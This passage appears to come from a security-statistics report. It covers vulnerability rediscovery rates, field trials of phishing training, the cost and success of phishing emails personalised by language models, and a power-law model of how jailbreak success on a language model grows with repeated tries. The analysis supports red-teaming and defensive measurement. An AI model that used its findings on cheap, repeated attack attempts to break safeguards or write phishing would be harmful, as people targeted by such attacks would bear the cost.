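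Much of the gap between the studies probably exists because they looked at different kinds of flaws. People who build exploits for governments want flaws that will stay secret, while people who report bugs for a reward often use the same tools and find the same easy flaws. Figures that the bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues fit this explanation, since duplicates were less common among its most severe flaws (16.9%) than in the next two severity grades (28.1% and 25.8%).

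In slides on *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon defines the collision rate as the share of flaws "independently discovered and disclosed" in a given period. If a second government found one of the flaws and also kept it secret, RAND would not have counted it. The 5.7% is therefore better read as a minimum for how often others found the same flaws.

The higher rates miss some rediscoveries and include some false ones. Once a fix is public, people have little reason to report the bug again, and for some open-source projects the fix may come within seven days. The OpenSSL records credit only one finder for Heartbleed, though two teams found it within days of each other. Some people also inflate the count by submitting the same bug under several names to collect more rewards. Herr and colleagues corrected the first version of their paper, which had counted duplicates generated by Google's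 automated fuzzing system. That correction and a wider search of the records cut the Firefox rate from 17.1% to 14.0%.

### What the overlap implies for patching

The United States government has a formal process for deciding whether to tell a developer about a flaw or keep it for spying. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* observes that officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose if rediscovery by others is rare enough and flaws last long enough. Small differences in the rediscovery rate can matter. Herr and colleagues calculate that, of the 287 serious Android flaws developers recorded in 2016, others would find about 17 at a 6% rate and 63 at 21.9%.

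But the overlap rate alone doesn't determine how much patching protects. Suppose a vendor and an attacker search a program independently and with equal effort, and every bug is equally easy to find. If there are 200 bugs and each side finds 10 a year, the vendor's fixes are expected to remove 5% of the bugs the attacker finds. The expected share is also 5% if there are 20 bugs and each side finds one a year. The attacker needs only one bug, and usually has nine or ten left in the larger program, but has none left in one year out of 20 in the smaller one. Even a high overlap may not be enough. If there are 20 bugs and each side finds 10, the fixes remove about half of the attacker's bugs, which leaves about five.

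Secret flaws can also reach other attackers through leaks, without being rediscovered. A group called the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and one of the flaws those tools exploited made the WannaCry worm possible.

### When the finds are not a random sample

These estimates work best when each find is an independent draw from the same pool and every find is recorded. Security research often violates both conditions. When well-known researchers publish several flaws in one component, others start looking there, which increases the overlap between searches and makes capture-recapture underestimate the total. If an intelligence agency searches where nobody else does, the overlap shrinks and the estimate is too high.

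Unreported finds can distort the Good-Turing estimate in either direction. In the example of 500 reports, suppose that 10 other people each found a different one of the 20 bugs but didn't bother to file a duplicate report. With those finds included, the estimate would be 10/510, or about 2%. If attackers instead secretly held 20 other bugs, each found once, the estimate would be 40/520, or 7.7%. Attackers may keep jailbreaks secret too, so that they continue to work.

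The answer also depends on what counts as one bug. Shape of Code (2023) describes an experiment in which eight fuzzers tested one program and repeatedly triggered the same coding mistakes, 77 in all. Counting every crashing input as a separate bug would give a far larger number. Merging duplicates can be just as misleading, because if a developer's tracker keeps one entry per bug, every bug appears exactly once and f₁/n is 100% however thorough the testing was. Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas therefore insist on data on how many users ran into each bug.

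### Applying the estimates to language models

Records of attacks on language models have the same problem. Dziemian and colleagues counted each distinct wording in their prompt-injection contest as a separate success, so every success is unique and the estimated chance that the next one will be new is 100%. To estimate the chance of a new strategy, someone would first have to group the successes by strategy.

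*SCARCE* (2026) treats jailbreaks as rare events and estimates how often they would occur across a whole population of users, using a different statistical method from Good-Turing. Its estimates also depend on who does the sampling. The researchers added variants to expand a public set of about 200 harmful behaviours to about 2,000, but still judged it too narrow to represent real users, so they treat the share of hostile users as an adjustable setting.

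*The Architecture of Errors* (2026) comes closer to the fuzzing results. It proposes that within one area of use, the number of distinct ways a language model fails grows only with the logarithm of the number of failures observed. If so, going from 1,000 failures to 10,000 would reveal about as many new kinds as going from 100 to 1,000. The proposal covers errors in general, not only attacks. The paper presents it as a postulate that still needs testing, and suggests doing so by drawing samples of different sizes from a record of failures and counting the kinds in each.

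Red-teamers could do the same with successful attacks, grouped by strategy, and calculate f₁/n as well. They would need a new sample after each round of adversarial training, because training changes which attacks succeed. The result would apply only to the people and programs that made the attempts. A low result would mean that those red-teamers were running out of new strategies, but outsiders with other methods might still find some.

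## The UC San Diego Health trial of phishing training

Phishing training is based on much the same idea as adversarial training, that learning from one attack will help against the next. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) tested this on staff at UC San Diego Health, a large medical centre, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Their data cover 19,789 full-time employees, from doctors and nurses to finance and IT staff, who received simulated phishing emails over eight months in 2023.

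### How the trial worked

The medical centre randomly assigned each employee to one of five groups of about 3,950 people for the whole trial. About once a month, every employee received one simulated phishing email. Anyone who clicked the link failed the test, even if they would never have typed in a password or opened a file. The groups differed only in what the link opened:

- **Control:** an error page that did not mention phishing.
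- **Generic static:** a page of tips on avoiding phishing.
- **Generic interactive:** a sample phishing email, with questions about its warning signs.
- **Contextual static:** the email the employee had just clicked on, with its warning signs highlighted.
- **Contextual interactive:** questions about the email the employee had just clicked on.

Employees who did not click saw no lesson that month.

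The trial used ten different emails, which four subgroups within each group received in different orders. Without a control group, a fall in clicks might only mean that the later emails were less tempting. Apart from one email that a quarter of the staff got twice, each email was new to the person receiving it, although some shared a theme. The trial therefore mainly measured whether lessons carried over to other emails.

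The researchers removed clicks that came from Microsoft's automatic link scanner. They also dropped one month's data for each of two control subgroups, because a filter had quarantined nearly all of their emails.

All employees, including the control group, also had to take an online security course every year. Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short* gives its length as 35 to 40 minutes.

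### What the training changed

To judge the annual course, Ho and colleagues compared employees who had taken it recently with those who had taken it long ago, and found no sign that its lessons faded. Each additional 30 days since the course multiplied the odds of failing by 0.998 (95% confidence interval 0.996 to 1.000), so people did slightly better, if anything, as time passed. This is weak evidence against the course, because there was no group without it, and a lasting benefit would produce the same flat trend as no benefit.

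The lessons shown after a click did have a proper control group, and they probably had a real but small effect. Averaged over the ten emails, 13.76% of the control group failed, compared with 12.04% of the trained groups. The widely quoted "1.7%" is this difference in percentage points. Trained employees failed about an eighth less often. Ho and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allowed for the email, the month, the order of emails and each person's earlier failures. In that model, the odds of failing were 9.5% lower for trained employees (95% confidence interval 5.0% to 13.7%), which at the control group's average rate is only a little over one percentage point.

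The next table gives the results for each email. The trained column averages the four trained groups, and the differences are calculated before rounding.

| Subject of the email | Recipients | Control group failing | Trained groups failing | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New vacation policy | 17,923 | 31.0% | 30.8% | 0.3 |
| New dress code | 4,954 | 30.0% | 27.1% | 2.9 |
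| Speeding ticket | 17,676 | 20.4% | 18.3% | 2.1 |
| Building evacuation plan | 17,359 | 11.7% | 8.6% | 3.0 |
| DocuSign document | 23,526 | 11.1% | 10.0% | 1.1 |
| Medical document | 18,438 | 9.9% | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Shared document | 15,683 | 9.6% | 6.8% | 2.8 |
| Benefits enrolment | 14,691 | 9.0% | 6.8% | 2.2 |
| Stolen password | 12,720 | 3.4% | 1.1% | 2.3 |
| Suspended account | 4,931 | 1.6% | 1.9% | −0.3 |

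For about half the emails, these rates don't average to the overall failure rates the paper gives elsewhere, so small differences deserve little weight. No type of lesson did clearly better than the others, with the four trained groups' average failure rates ranging only from 11.9% to 12.2%.

The improvement would make little difference to an attacker who needs just one click. By the formula for repeated attempts, an attacker who emails 20 people has a 95% chance of getting at least one click at the control group's average rate and a 92% chance at the trained groups' rate. Sending about 15% more emails would cancel the difference.

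The attacker can also choose the lure. The vacation email worked best on both trained and untrained employees, and its success rate was only 0.3 percentage points lower in the trained group, a difference well within the range of chance. The trial did not include an adaptive attacker, but one who had seen these results would have sent that email and done almost equally well against either group.

### Repeat clickers and strong lures

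Across all groups, employees failed on about 12.7% of the emails, but 56% of employees failed at least once during the trial. Repetition explains most of the difference. Employees received an average of about 7.5 emails, and if everyone had a 12.7% chance of failing on each one, 64% would fail at least once.

The actual share was lower because some people failed repeatedly. The next table compares the results with those expected if all employees were equally likely to click, assuming half received seven emails and half received eight.

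| Number of failures | Expected if all employees were alike | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 63.8% | 56.0% |
| At least two | 24.5% | 25.9% |
| At least three | 5.9% | 9.8% |
| At least four | 0.9% | 3.5% |

The number of employees who failed four or more tests was nearly four times what chance would produce, and one person failed every test. This is the tail over targets, and it fits the lasting differences between employees that Hydari and colleagues found. The 9.8% of employees who failed at least three times account for about a third of all failures, so stopping all of them from clicking would still leave about two-thirds of the failures.

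Much of the rest comes from a few strong lures. The vacation, dress-code and speeding emails made up 27% of the emails sent but 54% of the failures. About 5,520 people clicked on the vacation email, but only about 1,940 employees failed three or more times in the whole trial. At least 3,580 of those who clicked, or nearly two-thirds, must have failed no more than twice, so they usually did well. It's hard to predict how well a lure will work from its theme, since the benefits-enrolment email also concerned staff benefits but was far less successful.

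A programme that teaches only people who click will reach many employees too late. The share who had failed at least once rose from 9.7% after the first month to 56% after the eighth, and hundreds of people avoided seven emails before falling for the last one. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021), an earlier study at a Swiss company, also found that some employees clicked repeatedly and many others eventually fell for an email.

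Ho and colleagues suggest that employers may get better value from technical protection. A password manager that fills in passwords only on the correct website can protect an employee however convincing the email is. A hardware key required at login can too, though neither stops every kind of phishing attack.

### Employees who finished the lesson

Most people hardly looked at the training. Between 37% and 51% of visits to the training page, depending on the group, lasted zero seconds, although software that blocks the page's timer may have caused some of these readings. The median visit lasted between zero and ten seconds, and more than three-quarters of visits lasted less than a minute. Employees completed only 24% of the lessons. They were about as likely to complete a repeat lesson as a first one, so fatigue with the programme was probably not the main reason for the low completion rate.

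People who completed an interactive lesson seemed to benefit. Their odds of failing a later test were 19% lower than those of people who received interactive lessons but completed none. Completing a static lesson made no clear difference, and each additional static lesson completed was associated with 18.5% higher odds of failing.

These comparisons can't show that the lessons caused the differences, because employees chose whether to complete them. Someone conscientious enough to finish a security quiz may already check links more carefully. Selection can also make training look harmful. An employee can complete several lessons only by clicking on several phishing emails, so those who complete many tend to be the most susceptible. The model adjusted for the number of earlier failures, but this may not fully account for the difference in susceptibility.

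Ho and colleagues argue that self-selection can't fully explain the interactive result, since people who chose to complete static lessons did no better. That comparison supports their argument, but interactive lessons took more effort to complete. Employees had to answer every question in an interactive lesson, but could complete a static one by scrolling to the bottom and clicking a button. They completed 32.6% of the generic static lessons but only 15.6% of the generic interactive ones, so those who completed interactive lessons may have been a more diligent minority.

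The randomised groups allow a fairer comparison. Averaged over the ten emails, the two interactive groups failed 12.00% of the time and the two static groups 12.07%. Finishing an interactive lesson could still help, since too few people finished one for any benefit to change the average much. An employer could test this by randomly requiring some employees to finish the lesson and comparing everyone in that group with everyone in a group without the requirement.

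### Whether the dose was too small

Companies that sell training reply that the trial tested a poor version of it. Roger Grimes of KnowBe4, which supplied the medical centre's annual course, told SC Media (*Does cybersecurity awareness training deliver any value*) that such studies are limited and never run training as his company recommends. In *Why Bad Awareness Training Fails*, Beauceron Security objects to showing the lesson on a page that opens after the click. It says employees complete 70% of its follow-up courses and spend a median of five minutes on them.

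The trial's design partly supports this objection. The 1.7-point difference covers everyone in the trained groups, including people who had not yet seen a lesson. Only about a tenth had seen one by the second month's email, and more than four in ten never saw one. If the lessons helped only those who saw them, their effect on those people could have been a few times larger than 1.7 points. Comparing trained and control employees after their first click would help test this, but Ho and colleagues don't report that comparison. They suggest that low engagement may explain why laboratory studies get better results. In one such study, volunteers spent 15 minutes on the material.

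The vendors' evidence that more training works also has problems. Beauceron Security says that people who complete its course click 40% less than those who don't, but this comparison has the same self-selection problem as the one for interactive lessons. KnowBe4's *Security Awareness Training and Simulated Phishing Work to Reduce Risk* reports that groups running weekly tests reduced risk 2.74 times as effectively as groups testing less than once a quarter. But KnowBe4's customers chose how often to test, and those who chose weekly tests may have taken security more seriously in other ways. Failure rates could also fall because the test emails became easier to recognize. In San Diego, replacing the vacation email with the one about a suspended account would have cut failures from 31% to less than 2% with no training.

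The evidence that more training wouldn't help isn't conclusive either. In the trial, employees who had spent more time on the lessons were no less likely to fail, but they had to click on more phishing emails to accumulate that time. Ho and colleagues also cite a study by Gordon and colleagues in which employees who had failed at least five tests in two years had to take an intensive course. They still failed more often than other employees afterwards, but they started out much worse, so this might have happened even if the course helped.

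Another reply, from the industry security group MM-ISAC, is that training should teach people to report phishing, and that reports from 1% of recipients are worth more than a low click rate. Ho and colleagues did not study reporting, because staff at the medical centre could report phishing in several ways. Training could still be worthwhile if it led to earlier reports, even if it barely changed how often people clicked.

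### A reproduction with graded lures

In *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*, Rozema and Davis (2025) looked at both clicks and reports. They randomly divided 12,511 employees of an American financial technology firm into a control group, a group that received lecture-style training and a group that also did an interactive exercise. Each employee then received one simulated phishing email. The researchers graded the lures with the NIST Phish Scale so they could compare lures of different strengths.

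NIST developed the scale because a click rate means little unless you know how convincing the email was. Slides from NIST show click rates from 3.2% to 49.3% for different emails. The *NIST Phish Scale User Guide* (Dawkins and Jacobs, 2023) explains how to grade an email. The grader first counts the email's cues, which are features that might reveal that it is phishing, such as spelling mistakes, a generic greeting, pressure to act quickly or a link that hides its real address. There are 23 kinds of cue, and every instance counts, so three spelling mistakes add three to the count.

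The grader then rates how well the email's premise fits the people receiving it. Four elements each get an even score from 0 to 8:

- how closely the email mimics a workplace process;
- how relevant it is to the recipients' work;
- how well it fits current events inside or outside the workplace;
- how much it makes them worry about not clicking.

A fifth score, also from 0 to 8, reflects how much training or warning the recipients have had. The grader adds the first four scores and subtracts the fifth, then uses the total and the number of cues to rate how hard the email is to spot as phishing.

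| Number of cues | Weak fit (10 or less) | Medium fit (11 to 17) | Strong fit (18 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few (1 to 8) | Moderately difficult | Very difficult | Very difficult |
| Some (9 to 14) | Moderately to least difficult | Moderately difficult | Very difficult |
| Many (15 or more) | Least difficult | Moderately difficult | Moderately difficult |

Suppose that an email about parking permits has six cues and scores 6, 6, 2 and 4 on the first four elements. With no training, the total is 18 and the email is very difficult to spot. If the employer has just warned staff about this exact trick, the fifth score might be 8, which is subtracted to give a total of 10 and makes the email moderately difficult to spot. The scale assumes that training makes a lure easier to spot, but Dawkins and Jacobs caution graders that what people learn does not transfer easily.

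In the experiment, employees clicked on 7.0% of the emails graded easy, 8.7% of the medium ones and 15.0% of the hard ones. Training made no significant difference overall, with click rates of 10.5% for trained employees and 9.8% for the control group. Rozema and Davis conclude that current training is ineffective, but their control group had only 462 people. By a standard calculation, the true effect could be anything from a reduction of about 2 percentage points to an increase of about 3.5, a range that includes the 1.7-point reduction in San Diego.

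The effect of training may also depend on the lure. It was 9 to 10 points more favourable on hard emails than on easy ones, and clicks appeared to rise on the easy emails and fall on the hard ones. The researchers describe the overall interaction as not significant, although its p-value of 0.014 is below the usual threshold of 0.05. There were few untrained employees at each level of difficulty, so the finding needs testing again before anyone relies on it.

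Rozema and Davis present the rise in clicks from easy to hard emails as a validation of the Phish Scale, but many of the grades in their appendix don't follow its rules. Two emails both have 14 cues and a medium fit, yet one is graded easy and the other hard. Another email, with 18 cues and a weak fit, is also graded hard, though NIST's table would put it among the least difficult. The experiment confirms that some lures work much better than others, but it doesn't show that the official scale can predict which.

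Training did not clearly improve reporting either. Trained employees reported 9.7% of the emails and the control group 8.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An earlier poster on the experiment, *Does Phishing Training Work?*, covered about 4,000 employees and found 37% more reporting with interactive training than in the control group. In the full sample, the increase was about 11% and not significant. For 9 of the 17 emails that drew both clicks and reports, someone reported the email before anyone clicked, but there were too few emails to tell whether training affected this.

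Rozema and Davis also warn employers against setting a target such as a 2% click rate, because employers can meet it by sending lures that are easy to spot. In the San Diego trial, only 1.6% of the control group clicked on the email about a suspended account, so that email would have met the target.

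## Longer phishing studies and lures that employees have not seen

The eight-month San Diego trial found a small benefit from lessons shown after a click, but a trial nearly twice as long found that a similar lesson did harm. For the longer trial, reported in *Phishing in Organizations*, three researchers at ETH Zurich followed 14,733 employees of a large Swiss company from July 2019 to October 2020. The company chose them at random from across its workforce, including logistics staff, shop staff and accountants.

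Each employee received eight different simulated phishing emails at random times. Five linked to a fake website and three had an attachment. The researchers counted both clicks and dangerous actions, such as entering a password or enabling macros (small programs inside a document). Only a randomly chosen half of the employees saw a training page after a dangerous action. The page explained how they could have recognised the email and offered a video and quizzes, but they didn't have to read it.

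| | Training page | No training page |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks | 3,593 | 3,087 |
| Dangerous actions | 2,730 | 2,155 |
| Employees who clicked on at least two emails | 801 | 647 |

The group with the training page clicked 16% more often and took 27% more dangerous actions than the other group, but the true size of the effect is uncertain. Employees saw the page only after taking a dangerous action, so it could only affect what they did after their first one. In total, 3,747 employees took at least one dangerous action. If half of them were in each group, the trained group took about 860 further dangerous actions and the other group about 280. It's hard to believe that one web page tripled repeat failures, especially as only 24% more people in the trained group clicked at least twice. The count of repeat clickers is probably more reliable, and it still suggests that the page did harm.

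The researchers suspect that the page gave people a false sense of security. Among those who answered a later questionnaire and remembered the page, 43% said seeing it made them feel safe, and 40% said the company was protecting them from bad emails. Some may have thought a security system had just stopped a real attack. Only 151 of the 1,000 people invited completed the questionnaire, so this explanation is plausible but not established.

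Warnings worked far better than training. A third of the employees saw a short warning that each simulated email looked suspicious, and another third saw a longer warning that gave reasons. Employees without a warning clicked 3,964 times, compared with 1,427 for those who saw the short warning and 1,289 for those who saw the long one. Warnings would probably help less against real phishing, because a company can only add one when its filter already suspects the email. The trial put warnings on simulated emails but not on other suspicious ones, so employees may also have learned that a warning meant a test.

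Earlier research on training was more encouraging. Baki and Verma (2021) reviewed 82 studies in *Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* and concluded from the pooled results that training significantly improves people's ability to detect phishing. But 45 of the studies reported too little data to pool, and some just asked participants to sort messages into genuine and fake. Those participants already knew to look for phishing, while an employee with a full inbox may forget to.

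### Whether the lesson or the reminder helps

A training page teaches people about phishing, but it also reminds them that phishing exists and may make them worry about what happens if they fail again. In *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024), Lain, Jost and colleagues tried to separate these effects at what appears to be the same Swiss company. In 2021, they sent 4,554 employees three simulated phishing emails over six weeks, at least two weeks apart.

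They divided the employees into nine groups. After a failure, some saw a training page immediately, some received a link to it the next morning, and some got no training. Within each condition, a third of the employees also faced the deterrent of an email, copied to their manager, warning that another failure would mean mandatory training. Another third could win a box of chocolates by reporting a phishing email correctly, and the rest had neither incentive.

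The next table covers five of the groups. A failure here means entering login details on the fake website.

| What happened after a failure | Employees who failed | Failed again |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 127 | 40 (31%) |
| Training page immediately | 151 | 33 (22%) |
| Training page the next day | 146 | 20 (14%) |
| Deterrent only | 136 | 21 (15%) |
| Training page immediately, plus deterrent | 143 | 20 (14%) |

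Employees who got the deterrent without a lesson did at least as well as those who only saw the training page. Lain and colleagues conclude that employees benefit from the reminder but not from the content. Their interviews with 25 employees support this. Almost none of those who remembered the page had gone through it, and the few exceptions said they already knew what it taught. The interviewees blamed their mistakes on workload and inattention.

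The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of the reminder, because it always came with a lesson or a threat. An employee whose manager has just received a copy of the warning has an extra reason to be careful. The effect of timing is also hard to judge, because those who got the link the next day had a week to complete the training, and their supervisors were supposed to check that they did. The promise of chocolates had no clear effect on reports or failures.

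Lain and colleagues also report that mandatory training did not help the most susceptible employees, but they tested this on so few people that they could have missed even a large benefit. In the group with only the deterrent, 21 employees failed at least twice and so had to take the training, and two of them failed a third time. In the group where nothing happened after a failure, 10 of the 40 who failed twice failed a third time.

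If reminders work by making people alert, their effect should wear off. Earlier experiments found that people retained phishing training for a few days to a few months, and Lain and colleagues planned their study around an estimate of 10 to 30 days. They suggest that the longer Swiss trial found no benefit because its emails, sent about every two months, were too far apart. The small benefit in San Diego, where emails arrived monthly, fits this explanation, though the trials differed in many other ways. Fading does not explain why the people who saw the training page did worse.

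Unlike knowledge of particular tricks, alertness should help against new lures as well as old ones. But employers would have to keep renewing it with frequent tests, which take up time and can annoy staff.

### A year of mandatory training

The longer Swiss trial left open whether compulsory lessons would work better. Tóth, Dubniczky and colleagues studied a European holding company that required them in *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025). In 2024, more than 1,300 employees of its 20 subsidiaries received over 13,000 simulated phishing emails, at most ten each. Anyone who failed had to complete a short course before going back to work. All staff also took an annual online course, and the company held awareness sessions in June and October.

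The failure rate fell from 8.5% in January, before the mandatory training began, to 2.8% in August. It then rose to an average of 4.2% in the last quarter, about half the January rate. Over the year, 35.5% of employees failed at least once.

The August figure is a poor measure of learning, because the company requires staff to take holidays in July and August. About one in four were away in any given week, and they ignored many of the emails or opened them only after returning. The last quarter gives a fairer comparison with January, but the study had no untrained group to show what would have happened without the lessons.

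Staff turnover probably hides part of any improvement. During hiring periods, new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but about 25% of the failures, so they were at least three times as likely to fail as their colleagues. They had all passed an introductory course, scoring at least eight out of ten. Repeated practice with simulated emails may teach something the course doesn't, or newcomers may not yet know what the company's real emails look like, which they would learn without any training.

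The choice of lures could also have affected the trend. The 31 emails had failure rates from 0% to 36%, and different groups received different ones. The most effective, a fake notification from the project-management tool Jira, went to two of the 30 groups, or about 87 people. If both groups got it in the same month, it would have raised that month's overall failure rate by about 2.5 percentage points compared with an average lure. Rating all the emails on a common scale of difficulty, such as the NIST Phish Scale, would help show whether the January emails were harder.

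Tóth and colleagues reply in part that failures declined at a similar rate for every emotional and contextual cue they tested. But these cues poorly predict how tempting an email is. Two of the emails were personalised, seemed to come from inside the company and appealed to helpfulness, yet one had a failure rate of 10.6% and the other 0.8%.

They also report that employees who got feedback after a failure were about 70% less likely to fail again. This figure comes from the share of people who failed only once, which would be high even if nobody learned anything. If everyone had a constant 5.1% chance (the average rate) of failing on each of ten emails, 78% of those who failed would do so only once. The observed share was lower, probably because some employees are more susceptible than others.

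Mandatory training may well have helped at this company. The fall from 8.5% to 4.2% is too large to be chance variation between individuals, and nobody received the same email twice, so any learning must have carried over to new emails. But the study can't separate the effect of training from the effects of the lures, the season or growing familiarity with being tested.

### Carrying a lesson over to a new lure

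When trained employees fall for a new phishing email, they may have learned nothing, or they may have learned to recognise only the emails used in training. Most field studies can't distinguish these explanations because every test uses a new email. An experiment could do so by training people on one kind of fraud, such as fake parcel deliveries, and then randomly testing some of them on another parcel email and others on a fake request from their boss. Untrained people would receive the same two tests. If training helped only with the parcel email, people would have learned to recognise that kind of fraud but not the fake request.

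Hydari and colleagues offer some indirect evidence from their 17 campaigns at a university. They noted which of five cues each email used: authority, urgency, money, curiosity and references to internal matters. They measured the similarity of two emails by dividing the number of cues found in both by the number found in either. For example, an email using authority and urgency and another using urgency and curiosity share one cue out of three, so their similarity is 0.33.

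Employees who clicked on one email and saw the lesson were more likely to click on the next than comparable colleagues who had not clicked. The increase was about 4.1 percentage points if the two emails shared no cues and 11.1 points if their cues were identical. The gap was larger when the same trick came back, which is when a lesson in spotting that trick should have helped most.

This suggests that people are vulnerable to particular kinds of lure, and that the lessons often failed to correct this. The estimates come from the model that gives the higher figure for the effect of an earlier click, so they may still include lasting differences between employees. Many employees remained vulnerable to familiar lures, so training doesn't seem to leave only new lures effective.

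The type of lesson may matter. When lessons combined an emotional or intuitive appeal with advice to report phishing, an earlier click had almost no effect on whether the employee clicked again. But each lesson went with just one email, so this result comes from only a few combinations of lesson and email and needs a randomised test.

New lures are harder to catch when phishing is rare. The psychologists Ben Sawyer and Peter Hancock found that people handling email miss a larger share of attacks when attacks are less frequent, which is called the prevalence effect. A better spam filter may therefore reduce successful attacks by less than it reduces phishing emails. Suppose a filter cuts the phishing that reaches employees by 90%, but their chance of falling for each remaining email doubles because they no longer expect any. Successful attacks then fall by only 80%.

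Phishing was quite rare at the Swiss company. In the last five months of the long trial, the researchers used employees' reports to find 252 large campaigns, totaling 28,830 emails. Even if all of these went to the roughly 21,000 employees who had a button for reporting suspicious emails, each received fewer than 1.5 on average. There must have been other phishing emails that nobody reported. Still, the simulated emails may have made up a large part of the phishing these employees saw, and one benefit of testing may be that employees see phishing more often.

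### AI-written phishing

Spear phishing, in which the attacker tailors an email to its recipient, used to take time for each target, but language models can now do the tailoring quickly. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 7,741 recipients, run as part of a university's awareness training. Generic emails drew clicks from 3.9% of recipients, AI-personalised emails from 10.0%, and human-personalised emails from 24.2%. The generic emails did about equally well whether a person or a model wrote them, so the gain came from the personal details rather than from better prose.

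The researchers put the cost of AI personalisation at about 3 cents an email. Their total of $150 for 3,310 recipients works out at about 4.5 cents each. At either price, a click costs less than 50 cents. The human-written emails were more than twice as effective, so an attacker with one valuable target might still write the email by hand.

AI did as well as human experts in a smaller trial. In *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found that 54% of recipients clicked on emails written entirely by AI, 54% on those by experts and 56% on those by AI with human help, against 12% in a control group. With 101 participants in four groups, each percentage could easily be off by 20 points. The same click rates appeared in a 2024 preprint, *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*,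 so they are weak evidence of what newer models can do.

More detail doesn't always make an email more convincing. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 American workers to rate simulated phishing emails written by GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. The emails had four levels of detail, from the name of the workplace up to a colleague and a shared project. The odds of people saying they would click rose 28% with each extra level, roughly doubling from the lowest level to the highest. But wrong or vague details made people suspicious. In the university trial, too, the most successful emails went to people with low to medium amounts of public information. The workers in the survey had supplied the details themselves and knew the emails were fake, so the survey measures what people find convincing rather than how often they would click.

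These trials didn't compare trained and untrained recipients, so they can't show whether training works less well against personalised emails. But their results suggest that an attacker could easily offset a small benefit from training by personalising emails. If training prevented an eighth of clicks, as in San Diego, the rate for AI-personalised emails would drop from 10.0% to about 8.8%, still more than twice the rate for generic emails sent to people without the extra training.

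### How a few reports can protect everyone else

A phishing email sent to many employees can be detected even if only a small share of them report it, but the first report has to come early. The long Swiss trial measured how quickly employees responded.

1. A phishing email gets past the company's filter and reaches a number of inboxes.
2. An employee finds it suspicious and presses the report button.
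3. An automatic system examines it more thoroughly than the first filter could, for example by following its links.
4. Security staff check the system's verdict where necessary.
5. The company can then look for similar emails and block or remove them before more people respond.

Employees kept reporting simulated phishing emails throughout the 15 months. On average, they reported 9.4% of them. About 10% of the reports arrived within 5 minutes, 20% within 15 minutes and 30% to 40% within half an hour. Employees who regularly used computers for varied work reported 22% of the emails, while those who mostly used one specialised program reported 7.6%.

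Employees' reports were correct 68% of the time, or 79% if reports of ordinary spam count as correct. The automatic system handled most of the mistakes. Employees reported 7,191 messages besides the simulated emails, and security staff had to decide on only 689 of them, about 1.5 a day.

The researchers estimate that if an attack reached 100 people, someone would report it within five minutes "with high probability". Their average figures support a somewhat weaker claim. The next table assumes that recipients decide independently, that 9.4% report the email, and that 35% of reports arrive within half an hour.

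| Employees who receive the email | Chance of a report within 5 minutes | Chance of a report within 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 20 | 17% | 49% |
| 100 | 61% | 96% |
| 1,000 | over 99% | over 99% |

The trial sent its emails at random times, so it didn't measure the response to a single mass attack. It also doesn't show how many people would click before the company acted. Reporting still has an important advantage against new lures, because the employer doesn't have to predict them.

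An attacker can respond by sending each lure to fewer people. With 20 recipients, the chance of a report within half an hour is only about even. If every target gets a different email, a report protects nobody else unless the security team can connect the emails through something they share, such as the address of the fake website. Francia and colleagues found that as emails became more personal, people who didn't intend to click became less likely to say they would report them and more likely to say they would just delete them.

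Writing a separate email for every employee was once too expensive for most attackers. At the prices in Czybik and colleagues' trial, doing so for 1,000 employees would cost less than $50.

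## How often a language model fails as attempts multiply

Unlike a workforce, a language model usually keeps no memory of earlier attempts. An attacker can therefore send it the same request thousands of times, perhaps with small changes to the wording, and needs only one harmful answer. Testers measure how failures accumulate by counting how many requests have produced at least one harmful answer after a given number of tries.

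Some requests are much harder to break than others, so testers who apply the formula for repeated attempts to a whole set of requests with one average p will overstate the attacker's success, as CAISI's hijacking tasks showed.

### How a mixture of requests produces a power law

Suppose that each harmful request has its own p and that the tries are independent. All k tries on a request fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so the share of requests still unbroken after k tries is

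U(k) = the average of (1 − p)^k over all requests.

If every request has p = 1/3, this is (2/3)^k, which falls exponentially. Now let p vary according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Its density is proportional to p^(α−1)·(1 − p)^(β−1), and a small α puts many requests close to zero. Multiplying the density by (1 − p)^k only raises the exponent of (1 − p) by k, so the average is a ratio of two standard integrals:

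U(k) = Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+k) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+k)].

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to numbers that aren't whole. For large k, the ratio Γ(β+k)/Γ(α+β+k) is close to k^(−α), and therefore

U(k) ≈ C·k^(−α), where C = Γ(α+β)/Γ(β).

The unbroken share, U(k), now falls as a power of k. With α = 0.5 and β = 1, the average p is still α/(α+β) = 1/3, and U(k) is about 0.886/√k.

| Tries per request | Unbroken if every p is 1/3 | Unbroken if p follows Beta(0.5, 1) |
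|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| 10 | 1.7% | 27.0% |
| 100 | about 2.5 × 10^(−18) | 8.8% |
| 1,000 | about 10^(−176) | 2.8% |

After 100 tries at each request, an attacker has almost certainly broken the requests where p, the chance that a single try succeeds, is far above 1/100, and has broken few of those where p is far below it. In this distribution, the share of requests with p below x is √x, so 10% have p below 1/100, close to the 8.8% that remain unbroken. Halving the unbroken share takes four times as many tries.

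The average chance that a request succeeds on the first try is 33%, but for requests that have failed 100 times, the chance on the next try is only about 0.5%. The chance is lower because the easier requests have already succeeded and only the harder ones remain, not because the model has become more robust.

The K/t law for software arises in a similar way, because testers find the common bugs first. In software the slow decline left bugs for attackers to find, but with a language model it leaves requests that attackers still can't get it to answer. This protects the defender only if the attacker wants those particular answers. An attacker who would settle for any harmful answer would have a 98% chance of getting one by trying ten different requests once each.

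### Power laws in measured attacks

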